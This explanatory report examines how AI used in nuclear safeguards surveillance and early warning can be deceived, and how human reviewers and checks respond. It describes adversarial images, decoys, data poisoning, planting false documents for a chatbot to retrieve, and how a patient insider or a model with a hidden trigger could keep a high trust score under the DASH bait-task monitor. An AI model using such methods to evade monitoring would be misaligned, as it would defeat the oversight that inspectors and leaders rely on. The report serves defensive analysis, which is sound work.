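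Software that answers questions about documents can show its sources. PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) describes AJAX, an early-stage tool that answers questions about nuclear research and retrieves the documents that contain the evidence. Those documents help only if they are genuine. Similarly, if a dummy cylinder triggers an alert, the program's explanation will correctly highlight the cylinder, which may make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion. Explaining only the alerts also doesn't help analysts find what the program missed in clips that nobody opens.

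Another choice is to show how uncertain the software is. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, a study of a simulated surveillance team, use a model that divides its confidence between the possible answers and an amount *u* for "don't know". The simulated team asks a human analyst for help when *u* is above 0.25. It then combines their views with

*P* = *b* + *a* · *u*,

where *b* is the model's belief in an answer, *a* is the probability the analyst gives it and *P* is the final probability. Suppose the model puts 0.45 on a cask, 0.25 on an empty room and 0.30 on "don't know". If the analyst thinks a cask is 90% likely, the final probability is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.72. If the analyst thinks it is only 10% likely, the result is 0.48, and the team concludes that the room is probably empty.

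This works well when the model reports its uncertainty. But suppose an altered image makes the model put 0.95 on an empty room, 0.01 on a cask and 0.04 on "don't know". The team never asks the analyst, and even an analyst who was certain of the cask could raise the cask's probability only to 0.05. Because the formula gives people the least influence when the model is confidently wrong, which is what a deceiver would aim for, uncertainty displays cannot replace random checks.

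An inspectorate can also have people judge an image before they see the software's answer. Suppose the software misses 10% of deceptive images and a person working independently also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of deceptive images get past both. If the person instead sees the software's answer first and simply accepts it half the time, they miss 55% of the images the software missed (50% from copying and 5% from their own mistakes), so 5.5% of deceptive images get past both. Parada and colleagues propose running AI in parallel with expert analysis to get an alternative assessment, which is worth most if neither assessment influences the other.

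If the reviewer judged every clip first, most of the time savings would be lost. A quicker method is to mix the 11 flagged clips with a random sample of unflagged ones and hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer would then judge each clip without knowing whether the software had flagged it.

To set a threshold, the team has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. According to the IAEA slides, surveillance AI has to penalise false negatives. During training, for example, developers can count a missed cask as 20 errors and a false alarm as one. Hague told the 2021 workshop that analysts typically prefer high recall, meaning they would rather open harmless clips than miss a real event. At the same workshop, Sheffield said that the decisions these systems support leave little tolerance for false positives. The two views are compatible if an alert leads only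 to a second look, while an accusation against a state requires much stronger evidence.

That second look takes time. In the first section's invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 caught one more genuine movement but raised the number of alerts from 40 to 210. At three minutes a clip, the 170 extra alerts add 8.5 hours of work per camera every six months, which would require about 14 more full-time reviewers across 1,400 cameras. Hague recommended that researchers and analysts settle such trade-offs together and revisit them as priorities change.

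### Testing the team with known cases

Real diversion is so rare that a reviewer could spend a career without seeing a case. An inspectorate can keep reviewers alert, and measure how well they do, by adding test clips whose answers it knows to the footage they review. If a team finds 17 of 20 such clips, its estimated detection rate on that kind of clip is about 85%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from 62% to 97%.

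The tests need to include altered images, patterns and covered objects, since a team that passes tests with ordinary footage may still fail when someone is trying to deceive it. The test clips should go to the software as well as the reviewers. The inspectorate has to keep a secure record of every clip, because mistaking an invented diversion for a real one could lead to a false accusation.

Wan and colleagues tested a more aggressive version of this idea. In their simulation, camera-carrying robots search for objects, an AI agent identifies what they find and a human analyst helps with uncertain cases. An attacker can take over any of them. A command centre, which the researchers assume is secure, keeps a trust score for each member:

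*T* = (*C* + 10) / (*N* + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*).

Here *N* is the number of tasks the member has completed, *C* is the number that matched the team's consensus and *t* is the time elapsed. If the score falls below 0.3, the command centre gives the member a "bait task" that looks normal but has a known answer. A robot might have to photograph a planted object, and an analyst might get an image the team has already identified. A member that fails goes out of service, and the team reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

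The researchers simulated each of four team designs 100 times. When they made all the members especially easy to take over, the team with bait tasks completed more than 80% of its missions. A similar team that repaired members as soon as trust in them fell, without checking them first, completed about 60%. A team with no defences completed about 10%. The bait tasks may have helped partly by avoiding needless repairs, which take healthy members out of service.

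The paper is less clear about its main result. It gives the defended team's success rate under the heaviest attack as about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusions, compared with about 10% or less for the undefended team. Even 60% is a large improvement, but it depends on numbers the researchers chose, including the assumed chances that an attack would succeed against a robot (30%), the AI (10%) and a person (5%).

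The simulation differed greatly from nuclear work. It used CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny everyday pictures mentioned earlier, which has no categories for people or trees, two of the five kinds of object that Wan and colleagues list. The analyst was also simulated. Trials with real robots and human operators are planned but have not yet taken place.

DASH also tests for a different threat, a traitor inside the team. In safeguards, the deceiver is probably someone outside the team who arranges what it sees, so an honest team could pass every bait task and still accept a decoy as real.

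Even against an insider, the trust score would react slowly if that person were patient. If *t* rises by one with each task, as in the published procedure, a member that disagreed with the consensus every time would get its first bait task after 23 tasks. A member that went wrong once in a hundred tasks would keep a score above 0.3 for more than 1,000 tasks. A surveillance model with a hidden trigger could keep a high score in the same way. For an inspectorate, regular tests at unpredictable times would be safer than waiting for suspicion, and DASH is most useful as a reminder to test the people as well as the software.

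### When everyone looks at the same picture

Suppose an operator removes a full uranium cylinder from a storage yard and leaves an identical empty one in its place. Before looking at the picture, an inspectorate thinks the odds of such a swap are 1 to 100. The picture changes those odds according to

new odds = old odds × (chance of this picture if the cylinder is a dummy) / (chance of this picture if it is real).

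If the dummy is good, the picture looks the same either way, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 100. Adding reviewers doesn't help, even if they are all careful and independent, because the picture doesn't contain the information they need.

An adversarial example fools only the machine. The image still contains the information needed to identify what it shows, so a person who checks the same image can catch the error. A second look can't reveal a decoy, because the image lacks the information needed to tell it from the real object.

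A different kind of measurement can raise the odds of a dummy more than ten extra reviewers could. Suppose an inspector measures the cylinder's radiation and gets a reading that a dummy would give 90% of the time and a real cylinder 1% of the time. The fraction is 90, so the odds rise from 1:100 to 90:100, a probability of about 47%.

People who favour teams can fairly reply that a good analyst always has more than the picture to go on. The analyst might notice that the number painted on the cylinder belongs to one the operator shipped abroad in March. The shipping record then provides a second piece of evidence, and the analyst contributes by thinking to check it.

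## The case for limiting AI in nuclear warning

People who would limit AI's role in nuclear warning argue that most of the checks that protect safeguards inspectors from deception take longer than the few minutes a leader may have after a warning. An analyst who doubts a photograph of a uranium cylinder can look for the shipping record, but nobody can inspect a missile in flight to confirm that it is real.

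Advocates of limiting AI in nuclear warning also expect a more capable deceiver, which may be a nuclear-armed state with its own satellites, hackers and intelligence service, or a third state that would gain from a war between two others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) thinks adversaries will probably use AI to corrupt the judgement of political and military leaders. Adversaries might fake a recording of a leader's statement during a crisis, or spread disinformation that distorts the indicators analysts use to judge whether an attack is coming. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and he does not oppose military AI in general.

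A model for early warning also has no real attack to learn from, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Developers have plenty of satellite recordings of test flights and space launches, so a model can learn to tell a rocket from a forest fire. But it has much less data for learning to tell an attack from a test, an accident or a deception. Developers can simulate attacks, but Shanahan notes that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

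The software's answer is also hard to question in the time available. A duty officer can phone a radar station and ask what the crew sees, but a deep network only returns a score. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Models have improved a lot since then, but an officer may still be unable to question a more accurate model in five minutes. Under stress, leaders may simply accept the software's answer.

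### Barring AI from launch, or from warning too

Nearly everyone in this debate opposes letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls that danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. But a ban on automated launch does little to protect against deception, because a president could still personally order a launch in response to a false warning without violating the ban.

Some people would therefore also restrict AI in the work that leads up to the decision. Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear command system. A tool that tracks ships might make a mistake that ends up in a summary, then in a threat assessment, and finally in front of someone who doesn't know that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and governments to study how such errors spread. If the combined effects turn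 out to be bad enough, he would accept outright bans. He does not want to halt the adoption of AI, and sees little risk in using it for warhead design or weapon safety.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative ways to end a crisis. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

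Neither of them proposes removing all AI from warning, which would be difficult. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan, and a very large number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. Anyone writing a ban would have to decide which of these count as part of warning.

It's also unclear how much AI these systems already contain. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Kimball named no particular system, so it is hard to tell whether the facts changed or the two men judged them differently.

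### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system examines its data every five minutes, and a real attack occurs in one of every 10 million of these periods, or about once in 95 years. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 periods without an attack, or about once a year. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate of attack.

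In 10 million periods, the system can expect

1 × 0.99 = 0.99 genuine alarms and 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100 false ones.

The chance that any given alarm is genuine is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Only about 1% of the alarms from a system that detects 99% of attacks would signal a real attack. Even if the system detected every attack, that share would barely change, because it depends mainly on the number of false alarms. An adversary who can trigger alarms adds to that number.

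| In 10 million periods | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original system | 0.99 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A system with a tenth as many accidental false alarms | 0.99 | 10 | 9.0% |
| The original system, with 100 alarms triggered by an adversary | 0.99 | 200 | 0.5% |
| The original system, with 1,000 alarms triggered by an adversary | 0.99 | 1,100 | 0.09% |

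An adversary that triggers about one false alarm a year halves the chance that any given alarm is genuine. If it triggers about ten a year, only one alarm in 1,100 is genuine, and the crew will probably stop taking alarms seriously. This could help a state planning a real attack, because it would not need to hide its missiles from the sensors.

An alarm would be more likely genuine than false only if the system raised no more than about one false alarm in 10 million periods. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, testers would need to run it for about 30 million periods, or 285 years, without a false alarm. They could replay old recordings faster than that, but those recordings would not contain the tricks that a future adversary might use.

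The 1% also depends on the political situation. Suppose that in a severe crisis an attack becomes a thousand times as likely, or one in 10,000 periods. The same system, with the same false alarm rate, now produces alarms that are genuine 91% of the time. A leader would be right to take such an alarm much more seriously, so a deceiver who wants to start a war would wait for a crisis. If a forged alarm is then as likely as a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine falls to 47%. Peacetime testing would not reveal the 47% figure, because it depends on the deceiver's intentions.

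### What people checked in 1960, 1979 and 1983

The best-known false warnings of the Cold War were caused by errors rather than deception, and none of the systems involved used modern AI. These cases are still useful here because they show what people relied on when a warning system indicated that an attack had begun.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the usual account, the Canadian deputy commander of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack seem unlikely. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. A radar echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, compared with about a thirtieth of a second for one from a missile 5,000 kilometres away, but the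 designers had not prepared the system for such distant echoes.

On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario meant for an exercise mistakenly went out beyond NORAD's headquarters, and American air-defence aircraft took off. Staff checked the satellites and radars that would have seen a real attack, and these had detected nothing. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a reassuring diplomatic account from the time by the US government, whose own system had failed. The account says that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, that none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

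On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had never been completely sure. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

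Some of these checks would have been easier for a deliberate deceiver to defeat than others. Anyone able to forge five missiles on Petrov's screen could have forged five hundred, so the check on the number of missiles would have failed. A forger would have needed access to several separate systems to pass the 1979 check on raw sensor data. Slemon's question relied on Khrushchev's very public visit to New York, which had nothing to do with the radar and which a forger could not have faked.

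The timing of Petrov's alarm also helped. An officer in his position would have had more reason to believe it about six weeks later, in November 1983, when NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer and Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. According to Eurasia Review, a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, though it left the extent of that fear uncertain.

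These cases only partly support limits on AI. Ordinary computers and sensors produced all three alarms, so excluding modern AI would not have prevented any of them. In each case, a person recognized the alarm as false partly because they had information the machine lacked, so a government could respond by giving the machine more information rather than limiting AI.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

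A case from 2026 did involve modern AI, though not early warning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran that spring, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response.

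Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

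Several other outlets carried the story, including Hindustan Times in *US military AI blunder* and The New Republic in *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. They all attribute it to CNN, so they don't add independent confirmation. CNN relied on unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times, four of them described the move to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that supplied the manifest information did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

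These accounts describe a mistake by the chatbot, and none of them suggests that anyone had deceived the system. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an untestable opinion about what China would have done.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish the failure. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats later cited the same near-miss in a letter about the president's own use of chatbots and asked for a briefing by 11 November.

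If CNN's sources are right, the case closely fits Shanahan's concern. The mistake arose in ordinary intelligence work, far from any nuclear command system. The second use of AI made the report look like a document that officers normally trust, and removed signs that might have made them cautious. People were in the loop throughout, from the analyst to the officers planning the boarding, but for most of that time they did not know what to check.

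A deceiver could try to get the same result by planting a false shipping document where such a chatbot would find it. An article in Eurasia Review describes a related danger in a hypothetical military exercise. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the label "exercise" is lost, an officer sees three consistent documents that all come from one fictional event. The error of 1979 began in much the same way. The article recommends keeping labels attached to exercise data through every summary and export, and having testers deliberately remove a label to see what happens.

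### How AI could make warnings more reliable

Supporters of AI in early warning reply that it could help reduce false alarms. The experts the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed hoped it would increase confidence in attack warning. Shanahan acknowledges that many of the scholars who worry about AI in nuclear command also see possible benefits, including better early warning and more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces. He still thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh these benefits.

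The arithmetic gives the supporters a strong argument. Suppose a second warning system, as good as the first but fully independent of it, checks every alarm. An attack would set it off 99% of the time, and a period without an attack only once in 100,000, so its agreement multiplies the odds by

0.99 / 0.00001 = 99,000.

The second alarm raises the chance that the attack is real from 1% (odds of 0.99 to 100) to 99.9% (about 980 to 1). Software that compared satellites, radars and other sources within seconds could therefore expose most accidental false alarms. In 1979 people needed nearly six minutes, a large part of the time a leader might have.

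The result depends heavily on the two systems' false alarms being independent. Suppose one in every hundred false alarms on the first system also sets off the second, because both receive the same exercise data or someone has deceived both. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a real attack by only 99, which brings the chance that the attack is real to about 50%.

A government might let AI cast doubt on warnings but not issue them. Such a tool could report that radar has detected nothing, or that the supposed attack matches last week's exercise. It would add no false alarms, and an adversary who fooled it could not use it to start a war, but could use it to make a real attack look doubtful. A state that is confident its missile submarines would survive a first strike can accept that risk, since it could still retaliate. Shanahan warns that AI might weaken this confidence if a rival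 learned to use it to find submarines and mobile launchers.

With this design, officers may also come to treat the absence of an objection as confirmation if the software's objections are usually right. Its makers would have to make clear that "no objection" means only that the software found no conflict in the data it had.

### What governments have promised

Official pledges of human control differ in what they cover. Shanahan traces the wording of several.

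| Statement | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover the information behind the decision? | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN working paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published version of that declaration | No | No | Yes |
| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |

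The 2022 paper promises human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Early warning surely informs such a decision, so on a plain reading the promise covers much more than launch. But the paper does not define "involvement". It could mean that officers examine the raw data behind each alarm, or that one officer looks at a screen and passes the message on. The draft American declaration included nearly the same wording as a best practice for governments, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

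The agreement between Biden and Xi is the most prominent of these statements, and it brought in China. It is not binding, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in warning, assessment and planning, as the American military has said it will. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping the AI subordinate to human authority.

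American policy has since changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes a memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it replaces Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". A framework issued alongside Biden's memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The change shows how easily one president can withdraw another's rule. It does not show that Washington has abandoned human control, and the new policy also calls for reliable and controllable systems.

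Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to it. He wants a formal, ideally binding commitment, with independent audits and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations. He also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would help against deception whatever software a country uses, because the country would learn that an attack was forged when no warheads arrived, about half an hour after the apparent launch of intercontinental missiles. States that fear a first strike would destroy their weapons or kill their leaders find it hardest to wait.

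## Do people notice when the AI has been deceived?

Every defence described so far leaves some deception for a person to catch, such as an analyst who opens a clip or an officer who doubts an alarm. That person may miss it, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. In the experiments closest to nuclear monitoring, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories gave people AI advice that was deliberately wrong some of the time and recorded how often they corrected it.

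### Sandia's search for a letter T

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments that used the same task. Participants looked at images of ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background and decided whether each image contained a true T, which had a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had crossbars set off to one side, so they looked a little like an L.

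The task needs no training, and psychologists have used it for decades. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues argue that the task relies on the same basic mental processes as specialised searches, such as looking for an object in a satellite image.

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each one $2 to judge 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. They removed people who answered carelessly, which left 1,435 participants across the five experiments.

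In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning algorithm had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves so they could control how often the aid was wrong. They warned participants that the aid might not always be accurate. It made three kinds of error: it boxed a wrong letter in an image without a T (a false alarm), put no box on an image with a T (a miss), or boxed a wrong letter in an image that also contained a T.

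In the first experiment, 37 people worked without any aid. They gave the right answer for 80.2% of the images and found about 74% of the Ts. The earlier summary by Gastelum and colleagues gives the participants' overall accuracy as 79%.

The second experiment had 208 participants and six aids, whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. Even people with the worst aid averaged 87% accuracy. That probably overstates the benefit of a poor aid, because these participants had a "master" qualification for consistently good work, which the first experiment did not require. The three later experiments did not require it either, and their groups with a 70% accurate aid averaged between 80% and 91%.

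To see how much people contributed, we can compare them with an imaginary participant who copies the aid, answering "yes" when there is a box and "no" when there isn't. The copier scores better than the aid because in a third of the aid's errors the image contained a T, so "yes" was right by accident. The copier's scores below are calculated from the number of errors of each kind.

| Accuracy of the aid | Score from copying it | People's average score | Gain over copying, in points |
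|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | 20 |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 11 |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 6 |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 3 |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 0 |

A more accurate aid leaves fewer errors to correct, so people's gain over simply copying its answers has to shrink somewhat. But with the aid that was 95% accurate, people got at most about one more image in 120 right than they would have by copying. They corrected some of the aid's errors but lost most of that advantage by making mistakes on other images.

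An inspectorate that looked only at a team's average score of 97% might conclude that the human check was working well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* criticises safety evaluations because a single average can hide rare but severe failures. It proposes testing people with strong, mediocre and poor AI on problems of increasing difficulty.

### Misses are harder to notice than false alarms

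Participants could catch a false alarm just by looking inside the box and seeing that the letter was not a T, but to catch a miss they had to search the whole image without any sign that it needed searching. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer when the aid was wrong. The first two rows come from the second experiment and the rest from the third, which had 587 participants and varied the mix of errors.

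| Errors the aid made | Type of error | 70% accurate aid | 80% accurate aid | 90% accurate aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, "master" participants | False alarms caught | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Equal mix, "master" participants | Misses caught | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Only false alarms | False alarms caught | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Only misses | Misses caught | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Two-thirds false alarms | False alarms caught | 58% | 73% | 89% |
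| Two-thirds false alarms | Misses caught | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Two-thirds misses | False alarms caught | 69% | 71% | 50% |
| Two-thirds misses | Misses caught | 46% | 39% | 26% |

In the last three experiments, people usually overlooked more than half of the Ts that the aid had missed. They found between 19% and 51% of them, depending on the group, while people with no aid had found 74%. Many participants apparently took the missing box to mean that there was nothing to find.

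Part of that difference may come from how the researchers excluded careless participants. They removed anyone who scored below 60% or failed several attention checks, which was 21 of the 58 people (36%) in the unaided experiment but only 12% to 13% of those in the last three. Someone with a 70% accurate aid could score at least 70% by copying it without looking at the letters. The aided groups therefore probably included more people who weren't trying, which would make the aid look more harmful than it was.

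In the second experiment, people caught significantly fewer false alarms with the 95% aid than with the 50% aid, which Matzen and colleagues interpret as complacency. They report little or no decline for misses, which were hard to find with any aid. Gastelum and colleagues conclude that people notice fewer of an aid's errors as the aid improves, which is a stronger claim than the full results support.

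In the third experiment, when two-thirds of the errors were misses, people caught 46% of the misses with the 70%-accurate aid and 26% with the 90%-accurate aid. When two-thirds were false alarms, people got better at catching false alarms as the aid became more accurate. Some of these figures are imprecise because each person saw few errors from the most accurate aids. In the second experiment's 90% group, for example, each person saw only four misses.

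The finding that misses are harder to catch is much more consistent, and it matters more here because the purpose of concealment is to cause misses. If the software otherwise works well and rarely raises false alarms, reviewers are in roughly the situation where Sandia's participants did worst.

### Cooling towers, novices and experts

Sandia's researchers also tried a task closer to safeguards work. They showed people photographs of real structures and asked whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the type that Farley, Gastelum and Shead had made a classifier overlook. The photographs without a tower showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam. Some participants worked without help, and others had a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time.

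The novices came from Mechanical Turk. Correct boxes helped them find cooling towers, but wrong advice made them more likely to misjudge a photograph than having no aid. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the aid lowered accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower, whereas in the letter task it had raised accuracy on images without a T. A novice who isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like may accept a box around a smokestack. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) adds that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most difficult photographs.

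The experts worked on the nuclear fuel cycle at Sandia. Correct advice helped them too, and wrong advice did them no measurable harm, since they did about as well on those photographs as experts without an aid. This is the most encouraging result for relying on human-machine teams, because inspectors are experts.

However, the comparison included only "a small number" of experts, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate harm. They also expect that safeguards staff will sometimes have to judge unfamiliar equipment and may then behave more like novices. An operator who knows this could exploit an inspector's inexperience by disguising nuclear material, for example by putting it in an unusual container.

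Wrong advice can sometimes harm experts' decisions too. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, a Sandia study of people who decide how secret a document is, warns that inaccurate suggestions could impair analysts' decisions, although accurate ones can improve them. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, found different patterns of results for letters and cooling towers, and recommend testing each aid on its intended task. By that standard, an inspectorate can't use either experiment to estimate how often its own reviewers would notice a cask the AI missed.

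### When an attacker chooses the errors

In Sandia's experiments, researchers decided which errors the aid would make. They matched the images so that the Ts the aid missed were no harder to see than the ones it found. This is a good way to isolate the effect of wrong advice, but an attacker would choose how many errors the aid made and in which images.

Suppose reviewers look at 100 images that each show a cask the operator wants to hide, and they find 40% of the casks the software misses. If the software misses 5 of the 100 by ordinary error, the number that stay hidden is

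5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3.

If an attacker has made the software miss all 100, the number is

100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60.

The reviewers are equally careful in both cases. In a test with ordinary errors, the team would find 97% of casks, but under attack it would find 40%.

Even the 40% rate applies only if someone looks at every image, as Sandia's participants did. The European video tool is meant to spare inspectors that work. If reviewers open only a fifth of the clips the software rejects, and recognise 40% of the casks in them, they find 8 of the 100 hidden casks.

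Reviewers might do better than 40% against some attacks. An attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels leaves the cask visible, and a large yellow cylinder is easier to recognise than a faint grey letter with a centred crossbar. Inspectors also have training and a strong reason to care, while Sandia's participants earned $2 whether or not they were right. Matzen and colleagues call this lack of motivation a major limitation.

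Other differences would make the reviewers' job harder. In the letter task, 60% of the images contained a target, whereas real diversions are very rare, and Matzen and colleagues cite many studies showing that people often miss rare targets. The participants also searched for only about ten minutes, judging by the average of five seconds per image in the unaided experiment, while an inspector has to stay attentive for much longer. With a good decoy, reviewers could catch almost none of the deceptions from the image alone.

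An attacker can also choose when to act. Matzen and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful after noticing an error and become complacent during long runs without one. The researchers could not easily test this, because each participant saw the images in a different random order. If they are right, an operator who can fool the software would benefit from waiting months to do so, while the inspectors learn to trust the system.

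### When people trust the AI too little

Reviewers could protect themselves from deceived software by ignoring it, but they would then lose its help on the many occasions when it is right. Suppose that reviewers who ignore the software find 74% of the casks, the rate at which Sandia's unaided participants found the Ts. A third option is to search each image first and then check the software's answer as well. If people's mistakes and the software's are unrelated, the results for 100 casks are:

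| How reviewers use the software | Casks hidden when the software misses 5 | Casks hidden when an attacker makes it miss all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They see its answer first and find 40% of what it missed | 3 | 60 |
| They ignore it | 26 | 26 |
| They search first, then add what it found | 1.3 | 26 |

Whether ignoring the software is better than relying on it depends on the probability *p* of such an attack. Relying on it leaves an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 60*p* casks hidden, which exceeds the 26 left hidden by ignoring it only if *p* is above about 0.40. A reviewer who must choose between these two options and thinks an attack is less likely than that should use the software. Searching first is at least as good as either option, with or without an attack, but it takes as long as working without the software.

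People in charge of nuclear decisions may be more inclined to distrust AI than to rely on it. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran as part of a project for the US State Department. ("NC3" stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) The players acted as national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. Over several rounds, they dealt with AI systems that combined data from different sources, advised on decisions and eventually helped choose targets. One round included attacks on the AI that supported their decisions.

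The players had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Some said that leaders know how much to doubt a human report but not when to doubt an algorithm. They worried about data poisoning, especially where policymakers relied on a single system that merged many data streams. Several warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources. Some players were willing to test an AI system during the crisis but not to use it.

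An attacker could benefit from this distrust without altering any data. Wehsener and colleagues point out that policymakers may mistrust a system without credibility when it is right and trust it when it is wrong. If a rumour that someone has poisoned a warning system is enough to make a leader ignore its alerts, a state planning an attack only has to spread the rumour. Distrust served Stanislav Petrov well in 1983 only because the satellite warning he doubted was false.

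The exercise is weak evidence of how much people distrust AI. Wehsener and colleagues say the size of the gap between human and machine sources needs further study. They also think the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers among the players, who knew which technical questions to ask.

The players' scepticism could be consistent with Sandia's results, although the two seem to conflict. The players knew they were discussing AI and had time to argue about it, whereas Sandia's participants made quick, repetitive judgements about images. A leader may be suspicious of an AI system in a meeting and still depend on an analyst who accepted its answer hours earlier. If CNN's account is correct, the officers who planned to board the Chinese ship did not know at first that a chatbot had produced the report, so distrust of AI would not have helped them.

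One suggestion from the exercise would help with both problems. A technical expert proposed distinguishing AI that generates hypotheses from AI that verifies them. Players could treat output from the first kind as ideas for someone to check and output from the second as already verified. A surveillance model that flags a clip for review is generating a hypothesis. If the inspectorate closes a case just because the same model flagged nothing, it is using the model for verification, which requires much more trust.

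### People and software against forged media

A large evaluation of tools for detecting forged media gives a better idea of what people and software can each do against deliberate deception. *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports on 111 tasks involving manipulated or AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Some tasks were to decide whether an item was fake, while others were to identify the software that made it or the purpose behind it.

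More than 300 people, tested as a human baseline, judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time. They scored 48% on AI-generated text, slightly worse than guessing. The software generally did better, but its performance varied greatly with the type of forgery. It was very good at identifying images made entirely by AI, but caught only 47% of images in which one picture had been pasted into another. It detected an average of 71% of deepfake videos.

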